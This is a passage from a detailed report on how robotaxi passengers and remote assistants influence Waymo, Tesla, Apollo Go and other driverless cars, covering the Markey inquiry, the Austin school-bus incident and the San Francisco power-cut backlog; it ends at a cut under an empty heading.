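Waymo also allows up to four stops on a trip, with a small fee for each extra stop. The car doesn't wait, which makes it less convenient than a taxi that does, even with the meter running. If a passenger gets out to buy a coffee, the car drives away and may pick up someone else, so she can't leave her shopping on the seat. The app keeps her itinerary for 30 minutes, and she presses a button when she wants a car to collect her.

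Tesla offers similar controls. Passengers in the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, can edit the destination in the phone app and use the car's touchscreen to pull over or get help, according to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide*. Teslarati, a news site that follows the company, reports that a trip can include several destinations.

For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed passengers in China of Apollo Go, the technology company Baidu's robotaxi service, and of its competitors Pony.ai and WeRide. The passengers described what they managed to find and use, but the apps may have offered more.

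The dates in the table show when each company's information was current, or when the passengers and researchers in China reported their experience.

| What a passenger may want to do | Waymo | Tesla | Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, from Deng and He |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the destination | Yes, in the app or on the car's screen (January 2026) | Yes, in the app (September 2026) | An Apollo Go passenger wanted to be able to (late 2025) |
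| Add a stop | Up to four, but the car doesn't wait (November 2025) | Yes, according to Teslarati (undated) | Impossible to do on the way, according to an Apollo Go passenger (late 2025) |
| Ask the car to pull over | Yes, in the app or on the screen (May 2026) | Yes, in the app or on the screen (June 2026) | A researcher got a car to stop by calling customer service (October 2025 to January 2026) |
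| Call support | Yes, in the app or on the screen (May 2026) | Yes, in the app or on the screen (June 2026) | Yes, through a phone icon on the screen (October 2025 to January 2026) |
| Open a door and leave early | Only if there is an urgent need (September 2026) | After an unexpected stop, only if instructed (June 2026) | Safety video and door sign gave different instructions for an emergency (October 2025 to January 2026) |
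| Choose or reject a route | No control described (May 2026) | Not among the controls listed for use during a ride (September 2026) | Impossible, according to a Pony.ai passenger (late 2025) |

### Choosing the route

According to Waymo's help page, the app shows the planned route as a blue line on the map once a passenger has requested a ride. The line may change on the way, for instance because the car has missed a turn or is avoiding a busy intersection. In September 2025 the same page stated that Waymo chooses the route, taking into account construction zones, traffic, the edges of its service territory and other conditions.

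The passenger can therefore see which way the car is going but not why. Waymo does have an accessibility setting that explains some of the car's behaviour aloud, such as why it is giving way, which helps passengers who can't see the road. Extending these explanations to detours would be a small step.

Waymo bases the fare on the most direct route, whichever way the car goes, so a detour makes the trip longer but normally doesn't raise the price. Waymo therefore can't profit from a longer route the way a taxi driver with a running meter can, and it loses the use of the car while the car sits in traffic. This removes one of the oldest reasons for arguing with a driver about the route, though a passenger who is late for work still has reason to object to a detour.

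A choice of routes might not have helped Alma either. InsideEVs notes that Waymo was introducing freeway driving gradually, and a menu can't include a road the operator doesn't yet let the car use. A choice of routes would be more useful to the woman who knew about the roadworks on the ring road, because the car could take either road.

Without a menu, she could still add the café on the main street as a stop to make the car pass it, but she couldn't tell the app to avoid the ring road. Waymo also has a setting that minimises walking, which the company warns may mean a longer route and a longer trip. Passengers can therefore accept a slower route in exchange for less walking, but not for any other reason.

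Waymo may have considered going further. *Congestion Mitigation in Vehicular Traffic Networks with Multiple Operational Modalities* (Brown and Das, 2026) cites a 2023 Waymo document titled "User-controlled route selection for autonomous vehicles", which sounds like what Alma wanted. But the reference gives only the title, company and year, and the paper uses it to support a different claim, that self-driving vehicles often choose the route that suits them best at the expense of other traffic. The citation is weak evidence that the document exists, and it doesn't show that passengers ever got the feature. Companies often describe inventions, for example in patent applications, that they never offer to customers.

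Brown and Das cite the section on selecting an alternate route in Tesla's Model 3 owner's manual to support the same claim. But a Model 3 has a driver, and Tesla's instructions for Cybercab passengers do not list this option.

A passenger who dislikes a route can still complain. Waymo's support staff record every contact and sort the records by subject so that the company can spot trends. The company's examples of these subjects are account set-up, requests for a larger service area, extra time at pick-up and promotions. The examples don't include bad routes, which may well have their own category, but passengers, like parcel customers, often won't notice that the software chose a poor road.

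### After a passenger taps "Pull over"

Waymo's "Pull over" button is in the app and on the screen in the car. A frightened passenger might not find the on-screen button right away, because it is under the cabin preferences, according to Waymo's *In-car features*.

When a passenger taps the button to pull over, the car confirms the request on the screen and through the speakers, and tells her that it is looking for a safe spot. The software uses the sensors to look for an open stretch of kerb and for other people on the road, and its detailed map to check the type of road. It also takes into account whether stopping there is legal, whether it would hold up traffic, and how convenient the spot would be for her. She can cancel the request during the search. Once the car stops, it warns her if a cyclist or scooter is approaching as she opens the door, and a support agent may call to check that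 she is all right.

A passenger can tell the car to end the trip, but the software determines where and when it stops, so her instruction is closer to a request than an override. Waymo doesn't promise to stop within a set time. At 30 miles an hour a car covers half a mile in a minute, so on a street with no free kerb she could easily end up several blocks from where she wanted to get out.

The delay usually makes sense, because a passenger looking at her phone can't judge whether a lorry is close behind. But she may want to get out because the car is driving badly, as on a Waymo ride through a construction zone in May 2026. The same software that misjudged the road then has to find a safe place to stop.

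Tesla has tried to give passengers a faster alternative. When it launched its service in Austin in 2025, the cars had one button for pulling over and another for stopping in the lane, according to Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas*. Stopping in the lane is quicker but may block other vehicles. Pulling over didn't always avoid this. EVwire, an electric-vehicle newsletter, described a ride from the launch period on which a passenger pressed "pull over" while the car was waiting behind traffic, and the car stopped partly in an intersection. In its 2026 guide, Tesla lists "Pull Over" and "Support" among the things Cybercab passengers can do during the ride, but not stopping in the lane.

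Any passenger, including guests without an account, can call support with the button in the car, but this also takes time. Waymo typically answers calls and chats within 60 seconds, and if an agent ends the trip, the car still has to find somewhere to pull over.

A car may also stop without anyone asking. In guidance from 2024, Waymo said that its software would stop the car in the road if it determined that this was safest, and asked passengers to stay belted in and contact support. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* likewise tells people to stay inside after an unexpected stop unless told otherwise. This is sensible advice on a fast road, where walking away may be more dangerous than waiting, but it depends on help coming soon, which passengers stranded in Wuhan could not count on. At an ordinary drop-off, passengers can open a Cybercab's doors with the touchscreen or a lever inside the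 car, according to EVwire. The lever seems better for an emergency, when the screen may also have failed.

### Three rides that went wrong

Mike Johns, a technology entrepreneur from Los Angeles, was on his way to catch a flight home from Arizona when his Waymo began circling a car park. In a video that news outlets reported in January 2025, he told a support agent that the car kept going round, and she replied that she couldn't control it. He said he had nearly missed his plane. Waymo said that he was delayed by just over five minutes and wasn't charged for the ride, and that a routine software update had since fixed the problem.

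Johns could not choose the car's path. He still wanted to go to the airport, so he had no reason to change his destination. Stopping the car would have ended the loop but left him in a car park with a plane to catch. He needed to tell someone to take the exit, an instruction a taxi driver would have understood at once.

The agent couldn't steer the car herself. In its 2026 safety plan, Waymo describes separate teams for talking to passengers and for advising the vehicle, so a passenger who reaches a person within a minute may not have reached someone who can help the car. The division has advantages, since calming an anxious customer and interpreting a camera feed are different skills, but it works only if the two teams can quickly pass problems to each other. The later software update protected other passengers from the same loop but came too late to help Johns.

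In the second case, from 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and asked the passenger for her phone number while she filmed them. The car stayed where it was because they were blocking it, and she couldn't make it leave. Other passengers described similar encounters that year. Waymo replied that its support agents are available around the clock and work with the police when necessary, and that such incidents are very rare.

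None of the three powers over a trip would have solved her problem. The car had already stopped, and changing the destination or the road wouldn't have made it move any sooner. She needed it to manoeuvre, perhaps by reversing away from the men, but the car's software makes such tactical decisions.

Passengers shouldn't have a button that overrides the safeguard that stops the car driving towards people. A frightened passenger might press it with a child in front of the car, and a drunk one might press it for fun. A taxi driver couldn't lawfully run the men over either, but he could sound the horn, back away or edge round them, and his presence might well have deterred them.

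Waymo has since given passengers some of this. According to the safety plan, the screen or the app may prompt them to signal an urgent need for help or to sound the horn. Staff can play warnings through the car's outside speakers, including one that the authorities are coming. The cars can also make multi-point turns to leave an emergency scene. These measures bring help sooner and may scare off a harasser, but the software still controls whether the car drives away.

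In the third case, Waymo ended passenger Sam Schwartz's ride early in May 2026 because it had restricted an area over a planned protest.

Waymo had told California's regulators that it might do this. It reserves the right to change where some or all of its cars operate at any time, and says it may temporarily reduce its presence near events such as parades. When one car meets an unexpected road closure, Waymo can quickly route the rest of the fleet away from it. Such restrictions protect passengers as well as cars, particularly because it is hard to direct a driverless car out of a crowd.

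If the restricted area was between Schwartz and his destination, he lacked the power to choose a route around it. If his destination was inside the area, he could no longer choose that destination, and at best he could be dropped off near the edge. Changing the destination in the app wouldn't have helped, because he could choose only from places where Waymo was still willing to go.

Waymo's support staff can now arrange a replacement car, the company's usual remedy for an interrupted trip. This is useful after a breakdown, but a second Waymo would have been subject to the same restriction. A conventional taxi might have taken the passenger further, and its driver could have looked at the crowd and decided whether to continue. If Waymo already knew about the protest when he booked, a warning would have been more useful than either car. The app tells passengers before they request a ride if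 they will have to walk far from the drop-off, so it could also tell them that the trip may end early.

The three cases also differ in how many people they could affect. The men in San Francisco blocked a single car, while a software fault like the one in the car park could recur wherever other cars met similar conditions. A restricted area affects everyone whose trip passes through it, and only the operator can lift the restriction.

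### What passengers in China said

Deng and He looked at ordinary robotaxi rides as well as the dramatic failures that tend to make the news. In October and November 2025, they interviewed 18 people by voice call for an average of about 55 minutes, asking each to describe a trip from booking to drop-off. They recruited through the Chinese social media platforms Rednote and WeChat, and through earlier participants. Interviewees had to have taken a robotaxi within the past six months, and the researchers asked for screenshots or trip records as proof.

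Because 16 of the 18 interviewees had used Apollo Go, the two researchers also took 22 rides across the three services and kept diaries. They did this partly to check the interviews, and discarded complaints that were no longer true. For example, one interviewee had said that heated seats weren't available, but some cars now had them.

The interviewees were all aged 19 to 29. Some had taken one or two rides, and one had taken more than a hundred. The sample can show what kinds of problems passengers have, but not how common they are. It also leaves out older passengers, who may find it harder to walk to a distant pick-up point.

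Several interviewees liked how robotaxis handled routes. One Apollo Go passenger trusted the cars not to take deliberate detours, and another said she could see exactly which way hers was going. They were comparing robotaxis with taxi drivers who might cheat them, and a visible route and a fixed fare help a great deal against that. But a Pony.ai passenger pointed out that the car offered only one route and no way to choose another. He would have liked to weigh time against cost, and thought some people would happily take a longer road with better views.

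Stops caused more frustration. One man in Wuhan said he could ask a human driver to pull up while he bought a bottle of water or collected a friend, but that a robotaxi couldn't make such changes. Many users complained of fixed pick-up and drop-off points, which some called "invisible bus stops". One interviewee said people might have to walk ten or twenty minutes to reach one.

A more flexible system could also fail. Another passenger, who had used all three services, chose his own drop-off point in an app and found himself beside a guardrail about 200 metres long. He had to walk along the road with cars passing close by. The map hadn't shown the guardrail, and he had no way to ask the car to go a little further. Waymo's "Pull ahead" button is meant for this situation. Pony.ai let the researchers drag the stopping point forwards or backwards at pick-up, but they found it hard to tell how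 far a movement on the screen would shift the car.

On the most alarming ride, which was one of the researchers' own, the car slowed down far more than seemed normal, and the first author panicked and wanted to get out. She couldn't see an emergency button, but eventually found a phone icon on the screen and reached customer service. A remote safety driver took over and stopped the car. Nobody explained afterwards what had happened. On later rides the researchers looked for emergency controls, and found an SOS button in Pony.ai's cars above the front passenger seat, where a passenger in the back could easily miss it. A control gives passengers very little power if they can't find it under stress, even if a help page describes it.

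Many interviewees wanted the car to explain its actions, especially after a sudden stop. One woman said her car sometimes announced that traffic was "a bit complex", and that it always seemed to use the same sentence. A man who had taken more than a hundred rides suggested that the car say what it had detected ahead and then ask whether he wanted to change the route.

Not every passenger wanted more control. One Apollo Go passenger worried that if she could raise the car's speed and it then crashed, she would be responsible. She thought the system would probably be blamed as long as she had no part in the decision. The same worry could apply to routes, since a passenger who insisted on a particular road might be questioned after an accident there. This objection is weaker for a short menu of routes, because the operator would have approved each one before offering it.

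## Remote assistants: people who advise the car

When a robotaxi comes to a street its software can't interpret, a remote assistant may give advice, which the software can reject just as the woman could refuse her phone's direction onto the ring road. The assistant takes the phone's place at level 4 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and the software makes the decision that was previously the driver's.

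Much of what is public about this work comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. On 3 February 2026 he sent 14 questions to seven companies that run or develop driverless vehicles: Waymo, Tesla, Amazon's Zoox, Motional, May Mobility, Nuro and Aurora. His office later published the replies in a single file. The first, Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), is from a company that develops driverless trucks.

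### One request, from question to answer

Waymo's assistants respond to requests from the driving software rather than watching over particular cars. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might help, and it may do so even when it could confidently carry on. The request goes to an available assistant who has passed Waymo's certification for that type of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether the car is empty or clean, while others require a path around an obstacle.

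The assistant has to work out what is happening from a desk. Zoox's assistants see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see the software's planned next move. Motional's assistants receive feeds from the exterior cameras and sensors but nothing from inside the cabin, and the car sends a proposed plan with its request.

Depending on the request, the assistant answers a question, approves the car's plan or suggests a different one. In Motional's example of a crowded pick-up area, an assistant might suggest that the car make two lane changes in a row to get past the blockage instead of waiting for it to clear.

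The software then checks a suggested path against what the sensors currently detect. In one of Waymo's examples, a car held off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, the assistant proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so. May Mobility's software can accept, reject or adjust a suggestion. A rejection takes effect at once, because the car doesn't act on a suggestion until the software accepts it.

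The car keeps driving or stays stopped while it waits for an answer. Waymo says answers take seconds on average, and that the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an answer arrives. If the car can't keep a stable connection, it looks for a safe place to pull over. After answering, the assistant returns to a pool and takes the next request, whichever car sends it.

Under this arrangement, the software determines when a person looks. Assistants can help when the software detects that it is uncertain, but the car sends no request when the software makes an error with high confidence. This may have happened when a Waymo circled a car park with Mike Johns inside, if the software classified each turn as normal. Johns had to raise the alarm himself, and he reached customer support.

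### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, according to its post *Advice, not control* (2026), published the day it answered Markey. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, though the true number is probably lower because some cars will be charging or being cleaned. Waymo declined to give Markey its operator-to-vehicle ratios, which it treats as confidential, so 43 is only an average, and the company has not promised to keep to it as a limit.

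Waymo has too few remote assistants for its robotaxis to be remote-controlled cars, as some people suspect. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, so there are on average at most 106 seconds of an assistant's time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. That is too short to drive a passenger across a city, but if a typical request took ten seconds, it would be enough for ten requests on every ride. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether the cars need help rarely or often.

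A shared pool of assistants works well unless the cars all need help at once, as the backlog during San Francisco's power cut of December 2025 showed. Zoox says it will reduce the number of robotaxis available if its assistants become too busy. That seems sensible, provided the company acts before a queue forms.

Waymo has centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. About half its assistants work in the Philippines, through outside contractors and under Waymo's supervision. They need a Philippine driving licence, a clean driving record and good English, and Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive.

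The most complex work goes to an Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, which deals with collisions, the police and towing. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo hit a student on foot, causing minor injuries. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

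The team can also move a stopped car in one situation. If a Waymo has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained member can prompt it to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that nobody had used this tool outside training.

### Advising a car and driving it

California's rules distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers. The California DMV defines a remote assistant as someone who gives a vehicle information or advice so that it can continue its trip. The assistant may also give the vehicle revised goals or tasks, or alert it that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. A remote driver performs "part or all" of the dynamic driving task in real time, which includes steering, braking, accelerating and changing gear.

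Waymo's 2-mile-an-hour tool comes close to remote driving. The person using it makes the car move without turning a steering wheel, and doing only "part" of the driving task is enough to count. Waymo doesn't regard it as remote driving.

Tesla's assistants more clearly go beyond advising the car. They can change its path, nudge it forwards or backwards, lock its doors and restart its systems. They can also alter its destination, which SAE International doesn't count as an assistant's job. As a last resort they can take direct control, but only when the car is stopped or barely moving, and they can't drive it faster than 10 miles an hour. Tesla's driverless service began in Austin, Texas, where California's definitions don't apply.

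The table shows the companies' answers alongside the delays listed in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Each delay is the time, in thousandths of a second, that a signal takes to travel one way between car and assistant. It doesn't include the time the assistant needs to think.

| Company | Where the assistants work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way delay |
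|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No, but a 2 mph tool can clear a lane | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Yes, up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not given |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | No | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | No | 100 to 140, 500 at worst |
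| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Aurora (trucks) | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | No | Not given |

Waymo never uses remote driving because, it says, driving remotely is far more sensitive to delay than giving advice. Zoox says that delay matters less for its cars than it would if people drove them remotely. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels almost nine metres in that time before a remote driver sees that a lorry ahead is braking, and it travels further before the driver's command to brake reaches it. When a remote assistant only advises the car, the software on board keeps tracking the lorry and brakes by itself.

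A lost connection is also less serious when remote staff only advise the car, because the car can still drive itself. Under remote control, it would lose its driver. Aurora says its trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or accelerating, so an intruder can't take them over.

These arguments are convincing for moving traffic but weaker for a car that is stuck. At 10 miles an hour, a car travels only about 1.3 metres during the same delay, which a careful person can allow for. Tesla says that direct control lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or one of its own staff to arrive. If a car has stopped across a junction and its software rejects every suggested path, further advice won't clear the junction. In such cases, Motional leaves the car stopped and, if necessary, sends someone out to it.

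### What the companies withheld

Markey's office published its findings on 31 March 2026. All seven companies had refused to disclose how often their assistants step in. Waymo also withheld detailed incident logs, its internal manuals and the exact limits of its system, citing commercial secrecy. May Mobility and Tesla gave similar reasons for leaving questions unanswered.

Waymo argues in its letter that competitors could use the frequency of requests to judge its engineering progress, and that the raw number isn't a useful measure because the software settles most requests on its own. The second argument has some merit, since a cautious system might send many unnecessary requests and look worse than a reckless one that sent none. But Markey had also asked for the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, although it would exclude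 the requests the software settled on its own.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, has a less charitable explanation. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* quotes her as saying that companies keep these operations quiet because the numbers would show how limited the systems are. She could be right, but nobody outside the companies can check without the numbers.

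About 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 were for getting past unusual stationary obstacles, and that share has since fallen to about 6%. The company presents the drop as evidence of better software. It may well be, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request grew, so the drop doesn't show that Motional's cars need less help overall.

Markey's office was also troubled by how much the delays varied, and concluded that each company was setting its own safety threshold. It acknowledged that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance, as opposed to remote driving. Waymo's overseas centres add a tenth of a second in each direction to an exchange that takes several seconds. The scene can change much more while the assistant is looking at it than during transmission, so the total time from request to answer probably matters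 more. Waymo described that time only as "a matter of seconds" and gave no worst case.

The objection to foreign driving licences is stronger. Waymo was the only company with assistants overseas, and the only one where a large share of assistants had no American licence. Training can cover local road rules, but a licence at least shows that someone other than the employer has tested the holder on them.

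On the day of the report, Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to investigate the industry's practices. In his letter, he called assistants an important safeguard that can also introduce new risks (Markey, 2026). He also promised a bill that would set standards for delays and for assistants' location and qualifications, and would require reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

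In May another bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, proposed requiring remote assistants, remote drivers and dispatchers for driverless trucks to be in the United States or its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). Aurora's remote assistants already meet this requirement.

California asks for more technical detail. A company seeking to test or deploy driverless cars must describe what triggers a request, how long responses take, what data the assistant receives, and the average and maximum delays. It must also explain how it tested that its operations can cope with those delays. This would give the regulator some of the information Markey couldn't get, but the requirements don't include how often the cars need help.

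### The school bus in Austin

At about 7.55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, and Texas law required drivers in both directions to wait because the road was undivided. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, uses video to reconstruct what happened next.

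An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed the bus on the Waymo's side of the road. An assistant in Novi then answered "No". The Waymo set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. A vehicle behind it did the same, and nobody was hurt.

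The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary report doesn't explain why the assistant answered "No". Markey's office asked whether the assistant had an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Neither explanation seems likely, because the assistant was in Michigan, not the Philippines, and Waymo's American centres have a typical delay of 150 milliseconds. Four vehicles went by between the Waymo's stop and the answer. A poor view of the bus, a misread question or haste all seem more likely, and a rule requiring assistants to work in the United States wouldn't prevent any of them.

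All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office thinks the Austin incident casts doubt on that assurance, and it does, but more for some kinds of advice than for others. A car can test a suggested path against its sensors, which will detect a cyclist in the way. It can't do the same with the answer to a factual question that its software couldn't settle. The Waymo had correctly stopped, then drove on because a person told it something false. Philip Paxson had a similar problem at the bridge in Hickory, where he was free to refuse the route but didn't know it was wrong.

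The assurance may still hold in a narrower sense. If a child had run into the road, the Waymo might well have braked, because the software still handles collision avoidance, whatever the assistant has said. But the law requires drivers to wait even when no child is in sight, because a car may be too close to stop once one appears. A vehicle that rejects advice only when following it would cause an immediate collision can therefore still follow dangerous advice.

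Waymo's general defence is that its cars behave better around school buses than people do. By January the Austin school district had counted about two dozen incidents, and Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, pointed out that none involved a collision, as Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* On East Oltorf Street, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus weren't Waymos. So other drivers break this law too, but a fair comparison would need to count how many buses each group met and how many it stopped for. The East Oltorf incident came a month after Waymo notified NHTSA of a software recall over school buses.

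The wrong answer affected only one car, whereas a faulty map can mislead every driver who uses it. But it was practically impossible to undo because the Waymo passed the bus within seconds. No passenger was aboard to object, and even if a passenger had tapped "Pull over", the car would still have had to find a safe spot before stopping. Waymo logs every exchange between a car and an assistant and audits them regularly. This may help prevent future mistakes, but the audits take place after the car has acted.

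The NTSB can't order Waymo to change its procedures, though companies usually adopt its recommendations. One useful change would be for Waymo to require a second assistant to agree before a car that has stopped for a school bus moves off. A mistaken "No" can send the car past children who are about to cross, while a mistaken "Yes" makes an empty car wait briefly behind a bus that isn't loading.

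## Fleets that stopped at once: San Francisco and Wuhan

Remote assistance can fail for a whole fleet at once if more cars need help than the assistants can handle, or if the cars lose their connection to the company. Waymo's assistants fell behind on requests during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. In March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan, in central China, most likely because they lost their connection, although Baidu had not confirmed this by September 2026.

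### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Fortune (2025) reported that a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco that Saturday. Nearly a third of the city lost power from Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the local utility.

Much of what we know about the day comes from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission. In one, Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions. The other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), was filed by the agency that runs the city's public transport. It draws on fire department and dispatch records.

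Waymo detected the first dark traffic lights around noon. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns to cross. Sometimes the car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may go, and waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble in the first few hours. But when the first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2.20 p.m., a Waymo was blocking traffic there, and firefighters had to move it so that other crews could get in.

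At about 3 p.m. Waymo began sending cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power, but it kept offering rides. By about 5 p.m. confirmation requests were well above normal and answers were slow, so some cars stood at dark junctions until an assistant answered. Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site, described groups of up to five Waymos stalled at street corners in the rain, with human drivers going round them.

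The city sent out an ambulance at 5.14 p.m., but a disabled Waymo near Natoma Street and 7th Street blocked its way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5.28 to have the car removed, and again at 5.55 to ask when Waymo's team would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late.

Meanwhile, at 5.32, firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area. A Waymo still blocked Grant Avenue, and a fire crew couldn't get past it. Dispatchers called the hotline at 5.43 and were still on hold ten minutes later.

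Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 p.m. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), posted three days later. The cars were carrying passengers again by Sunday afternoon, except in the few areas still without power.

The streets did not clear as soon as Waymo ordered the suspension. SFMTA received the most reports of stuck robotaxis between 6 and 8 p.m. The suspension prevented new trips, but a car waiting at a dark junction probably still needed an answer before it could go and park, and it might reach more dark junctions on the way. People may also have reported some cars only after waiting behind them for a while.

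Waymo may not have acted entirely on its own initiative. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he called a Waymo chief executive that Saturday and asked the company to remove its cars immediately, according to a San Francisco Standard report reposted by Lightsource. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor reached someone almost immediately, the city's emergency management director told a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco.

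This had happened before, during an emergency in June 2025. Dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. Unlike a passenger, a city can speak to the people who control the whole fleet, but that evening its ability to reach them depended on knowing whom to contact.

### Counting the stopped cars

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos spent at least some time driving in the area without power. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the state defines as stops of two minutes or more when a car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo says the total includes waits in ordinary traffic, and that only an expert reviewing each stop could tell whether the car had needed help. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself.

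Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That is over four crossings for every long stop, so most cars got through most junctions. But the number doesn't show how well the software works without help, because assistants confirmed some of the crossings.

SFCTA (2026), an account by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority of a hearing on 2 March, refers to "at least 63" manual retrievals, but Waymo's filing doesn't give that number. Waymo reported only that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on and that the rest required manual retrieval. Since 4% of 1,593 is 63.7, the rest can't be more than 63. SFMTA did the same calculation and rounded up to "as many as 64". Unless Waymo gave an exact count at the hearing, 63 is an upper limit worked out from a percentage, and "at least" should be "at most". Some of these cars had already parked out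 of the way of traffic.

SFCTA makes a larger mistake when it says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That is the number of stops. Only 829 cars were there, so some must have stopped more than once.

The city's records are incomplete because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. SFMTA found 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. City crews moved stuck cars in at least four incidents, but Waymo knew of only two. SFMTA acknowledges that it can't easily separate the harm caused by the robotaxis from the harm caused by the power cut. Calls to 911 were about 40% above average, and the large majority were unrelated to robotaxis.

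The state commission has details of when and where the cars stopped, but the city can't see them because Waymo still treats them as secret. Without them, the city can't distinguish a car that waited two minutes on a quiet street from one that blocked a fire station for 40 minutes. Waymo first claimed that even the number of stops was confidential, and a judge reprimanded the company for refusing to disclose it, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo then released the total voluntarily on 30 January. The commission also asked whether the stopped cars had passengers. Waymo described how it generally helps passengers to get out, but didn't say how many had been aboard.

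### How a backlog builds

Waymo hasn't said how many requests its assistants received that evening or how long each took. A made-up example shows how a backlog can grow. The only reported number in it is Waymo's worldwide figure of 70 assistants, from February 2026, two months after the power cut.

Suppose that 800 cars each drive for 2 minutes between requests and that an assistant takes 30 seconds to answer one. If an assistant were always free, a car would drive for 2 minutes and wait for half a minute, so it would stand still for 20% of the time. But 800 cars doing this would send 320 requests a minute, and 70 assistants can answer only 140. A queue forms and grows until the cars spend so long waiting that they send only 140 requests a minute between them. From then on, the time from one request to the next is:

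800 cars ÷ 140 answers a minute = 5.7 minutes

The car still drives for only 2 of those minutes. It stands still for the other 3.7, or about 65% of the time.

At any moment, 280 of the cars are driving, 70 are getting an answer and 450 are in the queue. The assistants can't keep more than 280 cars moving, because they release 140 cars a minute and each drives for 2 minutes. A fleet of 350 would keep every assistant busy without a queue, and any more cars would just have to wait. Waymo could therefore take 450 of the 800 cars off the road and still have 280 moving.

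The table compares this with two remedies, assuming that requests arrive evenly.

| Illustration | Driving | Getting an answer | In the queue | Share standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 cars, 70 assistants, a request after every 2 minutes of driving | 280 | 70 | 0 | 20% |
| 800 cars, 70 assistants, a request after every 2 minutes | 280 | 70 | 450 | 65% |
| 800 cars, 140 assistants, a request after every 2 minutes | 560 | 140 | 100 | 30% |
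| 800 cars, 70 assistants, a request after every 6 minutes | 738 | 62 | 0 | 8% |

Doubling the staff helps a great deal but still leaves a queue. Cutting the cars' requests for help to a third removes the queue without hiring anyone, provided the cars can operate safely with less help.

The real backlog must have differed somewhat from this example, in which the assistants answer 8,400 requests an hour. Waymo's cars crossed only about 7,000 dark signals all day. Even if every crossing had needed one answer and all had taken place between 5 and 5.55 p.m., the cars would have made about 127 requests a minute, which 70 assistants could have handled at 30 seconds each. The assistants still fell behind, perhaps because answers took much longer or cars asked several times at the same junction. Far fewer than 70 assistants were probably available, too, because they also serve other cities and aren't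 all certified for every type of question.

The order in which staff answered the cars' requests may also have mattered. Bryant Walker Smith observed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking one another. If three are in a row, answering the second doesn't help until the first has moved, but a system that treats each car as independent doesn't give the first one priority. Smith also suggested, while calling it speculation, that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests may work badly once requests exceed capacity, making delays longer than the staff shortage alone would explain.

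### What Waymo changed

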